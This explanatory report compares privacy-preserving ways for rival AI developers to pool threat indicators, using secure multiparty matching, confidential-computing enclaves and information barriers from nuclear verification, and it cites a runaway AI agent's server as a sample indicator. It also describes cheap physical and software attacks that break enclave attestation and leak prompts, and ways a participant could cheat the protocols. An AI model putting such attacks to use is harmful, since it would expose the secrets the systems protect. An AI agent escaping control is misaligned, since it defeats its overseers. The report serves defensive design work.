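The disadvantage is that an item can lose its bin to another item, and the aggregator misses a match if this happens to even one of the $t$ parties. Let $p$ be the item's place in the order of priority, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last. The chance that all $t$ parties keep the item is at least about $e^{-p}$, so the chance that one table misses the match is, on average, at most

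$$\int_0^1 (1 - e^{-p})\,dp = e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

A single table would miss too many matches, but 28 tables bring the chance of missing a given match below $2^{-40}$, or roughly one in a trillion. Two refinements reduce the number of tables to 20. Every second table reverses the order of priority, so items with low priority in one table have high priority in the next. The parties also try again to place items in bins that are still empty.

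### The test on Canadian network logs

CANARIE provides internet access to more than 700 Canadian research and educational institutions, and 106 of them take part in its intrusion detection programme. The programme treats an outside address as probably malicious if it opens connections to at least a certain number of institutions within a set time. Arpaci and colleagues cite research in which this rule caught 95 per cent of the attacks on several institutions (its recall). That figure doesn't measure how many harmless addresses the rule also flags.

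Arpaci and colleagues collected a week of logs from 54 institutions in November 2023 and ran their protocol on each hour separately, with a threshold of three. On average, 33 institutions had addresses to contribute, the longest list had 144,045 addresses, and the aggregator took 170 seconds to find the matches. The slowest hour took 438 seconds, with 40 institutions and up to 220,011 addresses each. The method of Mahdavi and colleagues would have taken several days.

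The aggregator was a server with 80 processor cores. The 170 seconds don't include the time the institutions need to make their shares, and that step has become the slower one in some configurations. Even so, the test is good evidence that an hourly alert is practical with real data. The five developers would need much less computation, because with 500 indicators each, their aggregator would have only 300,000 checks to make.

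The researchers ran this test on stored logs. When they wrote the paper, institutions using the live service still sent their logs to CANARIE in plaintext, so CANARIE was an ordinary custodian that could read everything. Arpaci and colleagues presented the protocol at the NSDI networking conference in May 2026.

### Who has the key?

Someone has to compute the slopes, and anyone who can compute the slope for any item they choose can also test guesses. Arpaci and colleagues offer two ways to arrange the computation.

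In the non-interactive deployment, all participants share one key and keep it from the aggregator. Each participant computes its shares alone and sends a single batch of tables. This is fast and suits a group with a neutral aggregator, such as CANARIE, but it fails if even one participant gives the aggregator the key. If D did so, the aggregator could compute A's share for any address and look for it in A's tables. After 4.3 billion tries it would have A's whole list, just as with swapped hashes.

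The collusion-safe deployment divides the key among several key holders, who may be participants themselves. Each participant gets its shares by running an oblivious protocol with all the key holders, and nobody can compute a share if any key holder refuses to help. The lists stay private as long as at least one key holder isn't colluding with the aggregator. If all five developers were key holders, A would need to rely only on its own honesty. One of the five could then be the aggregator, so they wouldn't need a neutral party. This deployment needs five rounds of communication, and making the shares takes about ten times as long.

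In both deployments, the aggregator learns which participants hold each matching item, but not what the item is. This is fairly harmless if the aggregator is neutral. But if E is the aggregator, it learns that A, B and D have all seen the same item, even when E hasn't. By default, the participants also tell each other how long their lists are, and a developer whose list suddenly doubles has probably had a surge in incidents. Agreeing on a fixed maximum length in advance would avoid revealing this.

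### Who gets the alert?

The Canadian protocol alerts only the parties that already hold the item. If A, B and D have seen the address of a runaway agent's server, C and E get no alert, although they may be next. Arpaci and colleagues expect the affected institutions to share the address through MISP, an open-source platform for exchanging threat data. A university would probably do that, but a developer might not do it for a rival.

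Guan and colleagues therefore built a version that gives every party the full list of matches. Each party first finds its own matches, and a second protocol merges them without revealing who contributed what. With five parties and 1,024 items each, merging added about five seconds on a laptop to the 1,324 seconds an older method took to find the matches.

Alerting every party isn't always wise, because if the indicator points to an unpatched flaw in the systems of A, B and D, E learns from the alert what to attack. Guan and colleagues make the same point about organisations that would reveal a software vulnerability only to others that share it.

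The alert can also reveal who has been hit. If D and E compare notes and find that neither holds the indicator, they can deduce that A, B and C all do, because the threshold is three. To prevent such deductions, Guan and colleagues require the threshold to be larger than the number of colluding parties, and the total number of parties to be larger than the threshold plus the number of colluders. With five developers and a threshold of three, that allows only one colluder, but each bloc has at least two members.

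Yang and colleagues instead name the holders of each match, because investigators need to know whom to ask for evidence. They tested their two protocols with five participants and a threshold of three, the same as in the developers' case, and with lists of 16,384 items. The faster protocol was 15,056 times as fast as that of Mahdavi and colleagues, but at this threshold it isn't secure if any two participants collude. The other was 505 times as fast as Mahdavi's and protects a participant even if all the rest collude. Only one participant gets the result, and only for items on its own list, so the developers would have to take turns receiving it.

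### Counting and modelling instead of matching

Researchers had tried joint alerts well before this. *SEPIA* (Burkhart, Strasser and colleagues, 2010) describes a general system for networks. Each network splits its data into Shamir shares and sends them to a small group of computers, which do the calculations together. To test whether two secret numbers $a$ and $b$ are equal, the computers use the shares to compute $(a-b)^{p-1}$ modulo a prime $p$. The result is 0 if the numbers are equal and 1 if they aren't, so the computers can reveal whether the numbers match without revealing the numbers themselves.

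SEPIA reveals an event if enough networks report it and its total weight is high enough. The weight can be a severity score, so the developers could require three sightings and a minimum total severity, but they would have to score the incidents themselves. With 25 networks and 30 artificial events each, a run took less than three and a half minutes. The time grows with the square of the number of events, so raw logs with 100,000 addresses would take too long.

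Burkhart and colleagues also used SEPIA on real traffic from 17 customers of the Swiss academic network, recorded around the time of a worldwide Skype outage in August 2007. This test computed totals and other statistics but did not match events. On average, 65.6 per cent of the abnormal time windows looked abnormal only in the combined data, and 14.1 per cent only in an organisation's own data. Simple totals can apparently help an organisation tell whether a problem is its own or everybody's.

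*Secure aggregation of sufficiently many private inputs* (Veugen, Spini and Muller, 2025) describes a protocol in which each party enters the number of times it has seen a given indicator. The parties reveal the sum only if enough of the entries are above zero, and nobody learns which parties made those entries. In tests that simulated all the parties on a single computer, the protocol computed about 200 sums a second with three parties and three a second with 20. Extrapolating from the smaller runs, Veugen and colleagues estimate that 100 parties could process 10,000 indicators overnight. The parties must agree on the list of indicators beforehand.

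Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues (2022), in *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity*, computed on encrypted data. Each organisation keeps its own records and shares only intermediate results, encrypted under a key that all of them created together. They can compute statistics or train a model, and training took less than ten times as long as without encryption. Trocoso-Pastoriza works for Tune Insight, a Swiss company, and the paper describes the system as ready to become a product, so independent measurements would be useful.

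One model built by Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues predicted the threat level of events on a MISP server with 96 per cent accuracy. It relied heavily on whether an analyst had finished examining the event, which is no use in the first hour of an emergency. The researchers warn against treating its output as an assessment of the incident's risk.

The measurements in this table come from different machines and tasks, so they show what is feasible and not which design is fastest.

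| Design | Result | Collusion it can withstand | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arpaci and colleagues, shared key | Each party's own matches | Among participants, but not with the aggregator | 170 seconds for 33 parties with up to 144,045 items |
| Arpaci and colleagues, key holders | Each party's own matches | Aggregator with all key holders but one | Shares take about ten times as long to make |
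| Yang and colleagues, stronger protocol | One party's matches and who holds them | All participants but one | 505 times as fast as the 2020 method |
| Burkhart and colleagues | Matches and who holds them, or statistics | Fewer than half of the computers | Under 3.5 minutes for 25 parties with 30 events |
| Veugen and colleagues | A sum, if enough parties contribute | Fewer than half of the parties | 3 sums a second for 20 parties |
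| Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues | Statistics and models | All parties but one | Less than ten times the unencrypted time |

SEPIA and the Dutch-Austrian protocol need an honest majority, which D and E can't count on unless outsiders run most of the computers. The other designs resist collusion better, but the versions their designers tested all assume semi-honest parties.

### Guessing what the others hold

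D can again list an indicator it has never seen. Alone, it learns whether at least two others hold that indicator. If D and E both list it, they need only one more holder to reach the threshold of three, so they learn whether any of A, B and C has it. Any two developers willing to cheat together can do the same to the others, including two members of the larger bloc against D and E.

Arpaci and colleagues acknowledge that security against malicious parties wouldn't prevent this, since even the ideal trusted party would accept D's guesses.

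Some cruder forms of cheating can be prevented. In SEPIA, a network could enter the same event twice and so count as two networks, but the computers can check the shares for duplicates without opening them. Veugen and colleagues' protocol prevents a party that enters a 0 from counting towards the quota. A party can still enter a false 1, which they say no protocol could prevent.

Limiting the length of the lists makes it harder for D to try every address. With 500 entries per list and a run every hour, D would need more than 800 years to get through 3.7 billion addresses. With lists as long as the Canadian ones, D would need about three years.

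D could test guessed addresses much faster by breaking the rules. In the shared-key deployment with a threshold of three, each table has three bins for every permitted item, and D is supposed to fill the spare bins with random numbers. It could instead fill them with shares of guessed addresses, using different guesses in each of the 20 tables. Nobody could tell, because shares also look random. D would get 60 guesses for every permitted item, enough to try all the addresses in 18 days with lists of the Canadian length, although it would miss some matches. Key holders could count D's requests, but an honest participant also makes many requests per item, and D could use each one for a different guess. Security against malicious parties would help here, because D would have to prove that it built its tables from no more than the permitted number of items.

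Even a strictly enforced limit does little to prevent targeted guesses. If D suspects that an attacker rents servers from a particular company, D can submit a block of 256 of that company's addresses, which takes up about half of a 500-entry list.

Limiting the number of runs slows guessing further but also delays real alerts. Arpaci and colleagues cite a security company's estimate that over 40 per cent of attacks on institutions reach a second institution within an hour, and 75 per cent within a day. A daily comparison would often come too late to warn the second institution. The developers could perhaps run the protocol every hour but limit how many new entries each may add per day, with an exception for emergencies, though they would have to decide who may declare one.

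Successful guesses are at least noticeable. When D's false entry brings the count to three, A and B also get the alert and may wonder who the third holder is. In protocols that name the holders, they can see that it is D and ask for its logs. The aggregator might also notice that D appears in suspiciously many matches.

If the developers publish their alerts, outsiders can also draw inferences from them. Burkhart and colleagues describe attackers who send distinctive traffic to many networks and watch which of it leads to a public warning. The attackers learn which networks are monitored and can avoid them in future. A high alert threshold gives some protection, because small attacks don't trigger a warning.

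If each developer signs a sealed copy of its list before every run, D can't later claim to have submitted a different one. Someone would still have to open the list and compare it with D's logs to find the guesses. It would be better if D's logging equipment signed each record as it was created, but D owns the equipment and could tamper with it.

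## Can a sealed processor hold the data instead?

Private set intersection keeps the developers' lists apart. With an enclave, the five developers can instead put all their lists in one place, much as they would with a human custodian, and run an ordinary program on them.

The processor blocks all other software from the enclave's memory, including the operating system, which normally controls everything on a computer. It also encrypts that memory, so a thief who removes the memory chips should get only ciphertext. Before sending any data, outsiders can use remote attestation to check which program the enclave is running.

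According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts memory with a different key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

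Intel's early enclaves, called SGX, held a single program. Newer server processors can seal off a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia has added a similar mode to its AI chips, starting with the H100.

### One run of the alert

Suppose D owns the machine, and A wants to know whether it can safely send its list.

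1. The developers agree on the source code of a short program. It accepts five lists of up to 500 entries, finds the entries that at least three lists share, sends out the alert, deletes the lists and shuts down. Each developer compiles the code and hashes the result. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same file, they all get the same hash. So far, A has to trust only its own engineers.
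2. D starts the machine. Each layer of software hashes the next one before running it, from the firmware up to the matching program. The enclave also generates a new pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one to itself. A trusts the chip to record the hashes correctly.
3. A sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before. The chip returns a signed report containing the hashes, the enclave's public key and A's number. A checks the signature and compares the hashes with its own. Here A trusts the manufacturer's certificate, and trusts that nobody has copied the signing key out of the chip.
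4. A encrypts its list so that only the enclave can read it, and sends it. The other developers make the same checks and send theirs. The lists pass through D's network, but D can't decrypt them. A now trusts the chip's isolation and memory encryption.
5. The program sends each developer the alert and deletes everything else. A still depends on D to keep the machine running and deliver the message.

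If D had added a line of code that copied the lists to a disk, the hash would have changed and A would have refused to send anything. The random number in the challenge stops D from reusing a report it saved last week, when the right program was running. The public key in the report stops D from showing A a genuine report from one machine while collecting the lists on another.

A matching hash proves only that the machine is running the agreed program, which could still be unsafe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote login. After everyone has checked the hash, an administrator could log in and change the code. The developers would have to find such openings beforehand, which is harder when the people checking the code work for rival governments.

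The last step does not solve the problem of parties leaving early. D can wait for its own copy of the alert and then cut off the machine before A, B and C get theirs.

### Where the signatures end

A chip's signature can be trusted only if the certificates behind it can. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the chain for Intel TDX, in which an attestation key signs the report and a second key, certified by Intel, signs the attestation key. Nvidia has a similar chain for its chips. A can check every signature in the chain up to the manufacturer's key, which it has to take on trust. Anyone with that key could issue a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist, and A couldn't tell that the certificate was false.

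A also has to trust the lowest layers of the chip's software, which are secret and can't be rebuilt by anyone outside the company. Trask and colleagues argue that this is less worrying than it sounds, because every customer gets the same version and a machine's operator can't prepare a special one for one victim. That is a good answer to suspicions about the operator, but it doesn't help much if A suspects the manufacturer, who could put the same back door in every chip.

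### Speed, flexibility and the cost of a failure

Enclaves are much faster than MPC because they compute on unencrypted data inside the processor. *A Hybrid Approach to Secure Function Evaluation Using SGX* (Choi, Patton and Tian, 2019) describes SGX as running at the processor's native speed. The cryptographic protocol took almost three minutes to compare the addresses in a typical hour of the Canadian network logs, which contained fewer than five million. An ordinary program could count the repeats in a few seconds.

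Early enclaves slowed down when they ran out of protected memory. *PCT-TEE* (2020) found this slowdown in a private matching program when its data exceeded SGX's limit of about 96 megabytes. Current server chips can protect far more memory.

AI models also run at close to full speed. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same machine with protection on and off, using up to eight Nvidia B200 chips. Protection slowed well-configured models by about 1 to 3 per cent and training by 10 to 13 per cent. Poorly configured software slowed by 30 to 40 per cent. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but they report the bad results too.

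An enclave can also run almost any program. It could detect that A and B have written the same server address in different ways, check an entry against the logs a developer submits with it, or even run a language model. MPC can in principle compute the same things, but usually so slowly that designers build a special protocol for each task.

Some forms of cheating also become harder. In the shared-key protocol, D could hide extra guesses among random numbers. Here D submits a plain list, and the program can reject any list with more than 500 entries, although D can still use all 500 for guesses.

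A developer may want to contribute analysis software without showing rivals the code. Trask and colleagues suggest letting the developer hide parts of the code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The hidden code could still affect the result, so the developers would also need to limit what the result can contain. Otherwise D's code might hide entries from A's list in an alert that looks normal.

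The main disadvantage of an enclave is that one failure can expose everything. A hacker who gets into it has all five lists, including every entry below the threshold, just as if they had bribed a human custodian. During an MPC protocol, hacking A's computer exposes only A's list, and the hacker needs further accomplices or break-ins to get the others.

### Trials with AI models

Model evaluations raise a similar problem. An evaluator doesn't want the developer to see its test questions, in case they end up in the training data, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights. If the questions and weights both go into an enclave, neither side has to show them to the other.

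OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which ran on an H100 and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud. It used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the Institute's confidential questions.

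The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. The five AI developers could approve their matching program once and reuse it every hour, so human review would slow them down mainly when they changed the code.

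The pilot left several problems unsolved. The evaluator could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would usually want to hide. A larger model would need many chips, and the timing of messages between them could reveal something about its design. Participants also wanted a simpler sign that everything was in order, like the padlock in a web browser. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* concedes that the pilot missed the central milestone, because neither side was protecting real secrets.

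Google DeepMind took that step in August 2026, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model answered confidential questions inside an enclave with an Intel processor and a single H100. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran one evaluation with unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own questions.

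Trask and colleagues acknowledge several weak points. The evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code or rebuild part of the operating system to check that it matched, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Google also owned the model and the data centre, so AVERI was relying heavily on the company that the enclave was supposed to guard against. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, but D and E would probably refuse similar terms from A. The US standards agency NIST has also begun collaborating with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

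### Physical attacks for under $1,000

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on enclaves that use a small device between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Under 50 euros | Ability to read and change protected memory |
| WireTap | Physical access to the memory | No more than $1,000 | Secrets from SGX, including attestation keys |
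| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel machines and signing keys from AMD virtual machines |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the equipment for Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000. Both attacks work only on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5, so it threatens the latest Intel and AMD servers. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

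Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, and say a hobbyist could do the same. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that were fully up to date and had trusted status. With such a key, they could sign a false report that any program they chose was running in an enclave.

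Chuang and colleagues also got around Nvidia's protection, which relies on the processor's enclave to tie an AI chip to a particular machine. They presented a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as their own, then ran AI software without any protection.

If D did this to the alert machine, A would send its challenge, receive a report with the right hashes and a valid signature, and hand over its list. D could then read the list, and could also send a false alert or suppress a real one. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, but this is only mildly reassuring because a successful attack can pass every check.

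Intel and AMD reply that they never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel said it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and didn't plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It recommended an optional mode in its newer processors for some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations.

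This is a reasonable reply to a company that rents a server in a guarded data centre and trusts the guards, but it doesn't help A if D owns the data centre.

A full repair will probably require new hardware. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel adopted a weaker form of encryption on its servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

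### Attacks that need only software

Some attacks don't require anyone to open the machine. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed in *TDXRay* that the operator of an Intel TDX server can work out what a protected program is doing by watching which parts of memory it uses, even though the memory stays encrypted. They recovered an encryption key this way and reconstructed the prompts that users typed into a language model.

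The prompts leaked because a language model first looks up each word, or piece of a word, in a large table. An operator who can see where in the table the program looked can work out the word. The lookup happens in the main processor before the AI chip is used, so Nvidia's protection doesn't prevent the leak. Hornetz and colleagues found the weakness in all three generations of Intel server processors they tested. In November 2025, they reported it to Intel and the main companies that offer private AI services.

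A matching program that stores the developers' indicators in a table might leak them in a similar way. D could watch the program process A's list and compare the pattern with those produced by addresses D chose.

Programmers can prevent this by making the program access memory in the same order regardless of the data. With five lists of 500 entries, it could compare every entry with every entry on the other lists, which takes only 2.5 million comparisons. Lists as long as the Canadian ones would need a more efficient method. Hornetz and colleagues rewrote the word lookup for one language model in a similar way and found the slowdown acceptable. They also suggest running checks inside the enclave for signs of an attack, and changing how future processors keep track of data in their caches.

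Intel excludes this kind of leak from what TDX is meant to prevent, so whoever writes the program must prevent it. Intel did update TDX to try to stop some related attacks, in which the operator pauses a protected program after each instruction to spy on it much more easily. *TDXploit* describes a flaw in the new defence that made these attacks possible again.

### Whose building, and whose chip?

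Whoever houses the machine can open it, and the Battering RAM attack needs only inexpensive equipment. Suppose developers A, B and C are American, and D and E are Chinese. If D houses the machine, the Americans have to trust D not to open it, and if A houses it, the Chinese developers have to trust A. The Chinese developers also have to trust an American manufacturer, since Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American.

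*ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for states to compare their secret stockpiles of software flaws and find those that more than one state has, so that the states could consider disclosing them. Reinhold and colleagues chose MPC over enclaves because enclaves would require every state to trust the countries that make the hardware not to put in back doors.

MPC also needs hardware, and a state with no chip industry of its own has to use some foreign chips. But each participant in MPC can choose and guard its own machine, so D doesn't need to trust A's processor. With an enclave, everyone who sends a list has to trust the same processor.

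### Possible remedies

After TEE.fail, some operators began checking that their machines were in secure cloud data centres, or accepting only individual processors from an approved list. Such a list would help the five developers. Without one, D could buy another machine of the same type, extract a key from it and impersonate the agreed machine without having to attack it.

People still work inside data centres. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the Battering RAM attack, says that maintenance staff and government surveillance are possible routes for it and that it leaves no trace. The developers would therefore need to know who had been near the machine as well as where it was.

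Joint custody is a stronger version of the same idea. Guards from both blocs could watch the machine in a locked room, perhaps in a third country, and neither bloc could repair it or change its software alone. The guards would have to watch it constantly, including during delivery, because three minutes is enough for TEE.fail. They would be custodians of a sort, but they wouldn't need permission to read any data. They couldn't protect D and E against a back door already in the chip when it left the factory.

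Another option is to run two machines, one in each bloc, and send all five lists to both. If A's machine raises an alert and D's doesn't, somebody has made a mistake or cheated. The second machine makes false results easier to catch but weakens secrecy, because an attacker can get all the lists by breaking into either one.

The developers could instead use secret sharing to split each list between two machines with processors from different manufacturers. Neither machine would hold anything readable, and the two would find the matches by MPC, so an attacker would have to break into both to read the lists. Pairing an Intel processor with an AMD one gives less protection than it seems to, because TEE.fail affects processors from both companies and both companies are American. It would be safer for each bloc to house one machine and choose its processor.

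Even if both enclaves failed, MPC would still protect the lists. The MPC protocol should withstand malicious parties, because a bloc that had broken its own enclave could also change the program inside it. The developers would lose most of the enclave's advantages in speed and flexibility, but they wouldn't have to rely entirely on a chip that one bloc makes or a building that one bloc owns.

Hybrid designs can recover some of the speed. Choi and colleagues built a system that lets the designer run some parts of a computation in an enclave and others using cryptography. It was 38 times as fast as a standard cryptographic method for two parties. However, whatever goes into the enclave is still at risk if the enclave fails.

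Kerschbaum, Blass and Mahdavi (2022), in *Faster Secure Comparisons with Offline Phase for Efficient Private Set Intersection*, considered using an enclave only to prepare random numbers before two parties, A and B, compare their lists. The enclave never receives the lists, but B could still discover A's entries by breaking into it. A disguises each entry by subtracting it from one of the random numbers. If the number is 60 and the entry is 18, B receives 42 and learns nothing from it unless it has obtained the 60 from the enclave, in which case it can calculate the 18. The gain in speed is also modest, with the whole process at most 1.5 times as fast as the best earlier protocols.

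## What did nuclear warhead verification learn about machines that answer only yes or no?

Arms-control researchers have been trying since the late 1980s to build a machine that can handle one country's secrets and produce a result that a rival can rely on. Their problem is similar to that of the developers who share an enclave, and they have worked on it for much longer.

Suppose a country agrees to dismantle some of its nuclear warheads and another country sends inspectors to watch. The inspectors need to know that the object in the container is a warhead and not a fake that lets the host keep the real one. They could measure its radiation, but a good measurement would also reveal how much nuclear material the warhead contains and how it is arranged. Nuclear-armed states guard this information closely. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids them to help other countries acquire nuclear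 weapons, so they couldn't show the design to an inspector from a non-nuclear state.

US-Russian treaties largely avoided the problem of verifying warheads. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two countries instead verified the destruction of missiles and bombers, on the assumption that these were a good guide to how many warheads each side could use. This approach does not account for warheads in storage.

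### From the detector to the light

An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) described a simple one they had designed together. A germanium detector picks up gamma rays from a closed container. An electronic unit records their energies and checks whether they fit the type of radioactive material the host has declared. A green light means the material is there, and a red light means it is missing or there is too little of it. The unit then deletes its data.

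The two sides have to agree beforehand on what counts as a yes. The machine can check attributes, which are general properties such as the presence of plutonium. Or it can compare the object with a template, a measurement of a warhead that the inspectors believe is genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile.

Attributes are easier to agree on because the list needn't contain any secrets. But Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, point out that a host who knows the thresholds also knows exactly which fakes will pass. If the device checks only for two kilograms of plutonium, any object containing that much will pass. A template can distinguish one type of warhead from another and show that material is missing, but the template is secret and somebody has to store it.

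The question also has to stay fixed. If an inspector could change the threshold and measure again, he could ask whether the plutonium exceeds four kilograms, then two or six depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. After ten answers he would know the mass to within about a thousandth of the original range, even though the device showed only a coloured light each time.

### Two initiatives and no treaty inspections

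From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on the Trilateral Initiative, which was meant to let the IAEA monitor plutonium from weapons programmes while it was still in secret shapes. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the participants considered verifying that each object was a warhead or a particular warhead part. They decided that this would be too difficult and too sensitive, and settled for checking the plutonium.

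Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, set out the design. The device checked for three attributes:

- the object contains plutonium
- it has less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, which is typical of weapons material
- the mass of plutonium is above an agreed minimum.

The system needed both a neutron counter and a gamma-ray detector, because neither could establish the mass on its own. Its computers had no hard drives. They kept secret data only in memory that was erased when the power went off, and ran software from chips that nobody could rewrite. The operator could only press a few switches to choose the type of measurement. A separate "security watchdog" cut the power if anyone opened the system during a secret measurement.

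The device also had an open mode, in which inspectors could see all the data from unclassified test objects. The measuring equipment received no signal indicating the mode, so it had no obvious way to produce correct results in tests and false ones in real inspections.

American experts demonstrated one prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999 and another, outside the initiative, the following summer. Both had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when diagnostic information was unavailable, and the experts spent a long time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, with a one-way connection so that the host couldn't use it to interfere.

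By November 2001 the United States and Russia had almost agreed on a model verification agreement, Shea writes, but the Bush and Putin administrations were less enthusiastic about the project. In 2002 the parties declared the project a success and closed it, leaving each state to make its own arrangements with the IAEA. Shea is not a neutral source, but he says that practical questions remained. Scientists kept working on the design and demonstrated another prototype in 2009.

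The UK-Norway Initiative, begun in 2007, was the first attempt by a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear one to work together on warhead verification. In June 2009 the two countries staged the dismantlement of an imaginary bomb in Norway. Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain sent the inspectors, which kept British weapons secrets out of the exercise. A piece of radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times and got a green light each time.

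The participants in the exercise only pretended to check the equipment for tampering, which was the hardest part. Norway and the United Kingdom also admitted that nothing the inspectors did could confirm that the object was the declared type of bomb. They called this the initialisation problem. The inspectors could track a sealed container from room to room with high confidence, but they had to take the host's word for what was in it at the start.

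The two countries later adapted the barrier to measure plutonium and tested it on real samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. Their 2015 report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, still called it a research tool and warned that it would be difficult to use in practice.

No information barrier has yet been used in a treaty inspection of warhead dismantlement. Kowitt and colleagues state that no country has even attempted to verify the dismantlement of warheads under an arms-control agreement with another. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Diplomats are still practising, and VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a workshop with a tabletop exercise on verifying warheads. The lack of a treaty explains much of why information barriers haven't been used, but the devices weren't ready either. Kütt and Glaser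 (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that thirty years of research had not produced a system that both a host and an inspector would accept.

### Whoever touches it last

The host has to be certain that the device leaks nothing, and checking this is called certification. The inspector has to be certain that its measurements are genuine, and checking that is called authentication. Either would be fairly easy alone, because a host could certify a sealed box it had built itself and an inspector could authenticate a device that had never left his possession.

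Now suppose the inspector brings the device and the host takes it apart to look for hidden transmitters. When the host gives it back, the inspector has to wonder whether it now contains a switch that turns the light green on command. If he opens it to check, the host has to wonder what he put in. Each check gives the checker a chance to tamper, so whichever side handled the device last, the other has reason to distrust it.

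The same problem arises after the measurement. The inspector would like to take the device home and examine it, but the host can't be sure that it has deleted the data. Norway and the United Kingdom offered a compromise in which the inspector could examine every module after use except the one that processed the data, which is the one an inspector would most want to see.

People can make this worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an exercise in which the monitoring team didn't expect to have to explain its authentication checks to anyone. The host team wanted an equal say in the checks, partly because a badly conducted one could make the host appear to be cheating. The monitors found the host's requests controlling, and when they refused them, the host doubted their sincerity.

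Choosing hardware at random can help the inspector guard against tampering. If the host supplies ten identical circuit boards, the inspector can pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged only one board, there is a one in ten chance that it will be used. If all ten are rigged, the inspector will discover this when dismantling the nine, provided they know what to look for.

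Kowitt and colleagues describe a version that protects the host. The inspectors supply $n$ copies of the equipment, the host destroys all but two of them in testing, and the inspection uses the two survivors. They put the chance of undetected tampering at

$$p = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}$$

or about 2 per cent for ten copies. This is the chance that two rigged copies both survive. A single rigged copy would survive one time in five, so the formula seems too optimistic if one leaking device is enough to give away the secret.

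Both versions rely on finding the tampering when the device is taken apart. This is hard when the device contains an ordinary computer, as many barriers did. One American design ran on Windows XP. A modern chip has millions or billions of transistors, many too small for X-ray imaging to show. Researchers have tried to get around this by not recording the secret at all, or by using electronics simple enough to check.

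### Adding up to 100

The Trilateral working group looked for a measurement that would let inspectors see all the data without learning any secrets, but didn't find one. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to do it.

The object sits between a source of neutrons and a bank of detectors. Suppose each detector would count 100 neutrons with nothing in the way. The first detector would count only 37 behind a genuine warhead, because the warhead stops the rest. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes this detector to neutrons until it has counted 63. It then reads 63 + 37 = 100 with a genuine warhead in place. The host does the same for every other detector, with a different starting count for each.

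| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret preload | 63 | 48 | 20 |
| Genuine warhead adds | 37 | 52 | 80 |
| Inspector reads | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Substitute adds | 70 | 52 | 45 |
| Inspector reads | 133 | 100 | 65 |

The inspector sees only the final readings. If they are all 100, he learns that the object matches the preloads, but he could have written down the same row of 100s before he arrived. This applies the simulator argument from cryptography to a physical object.

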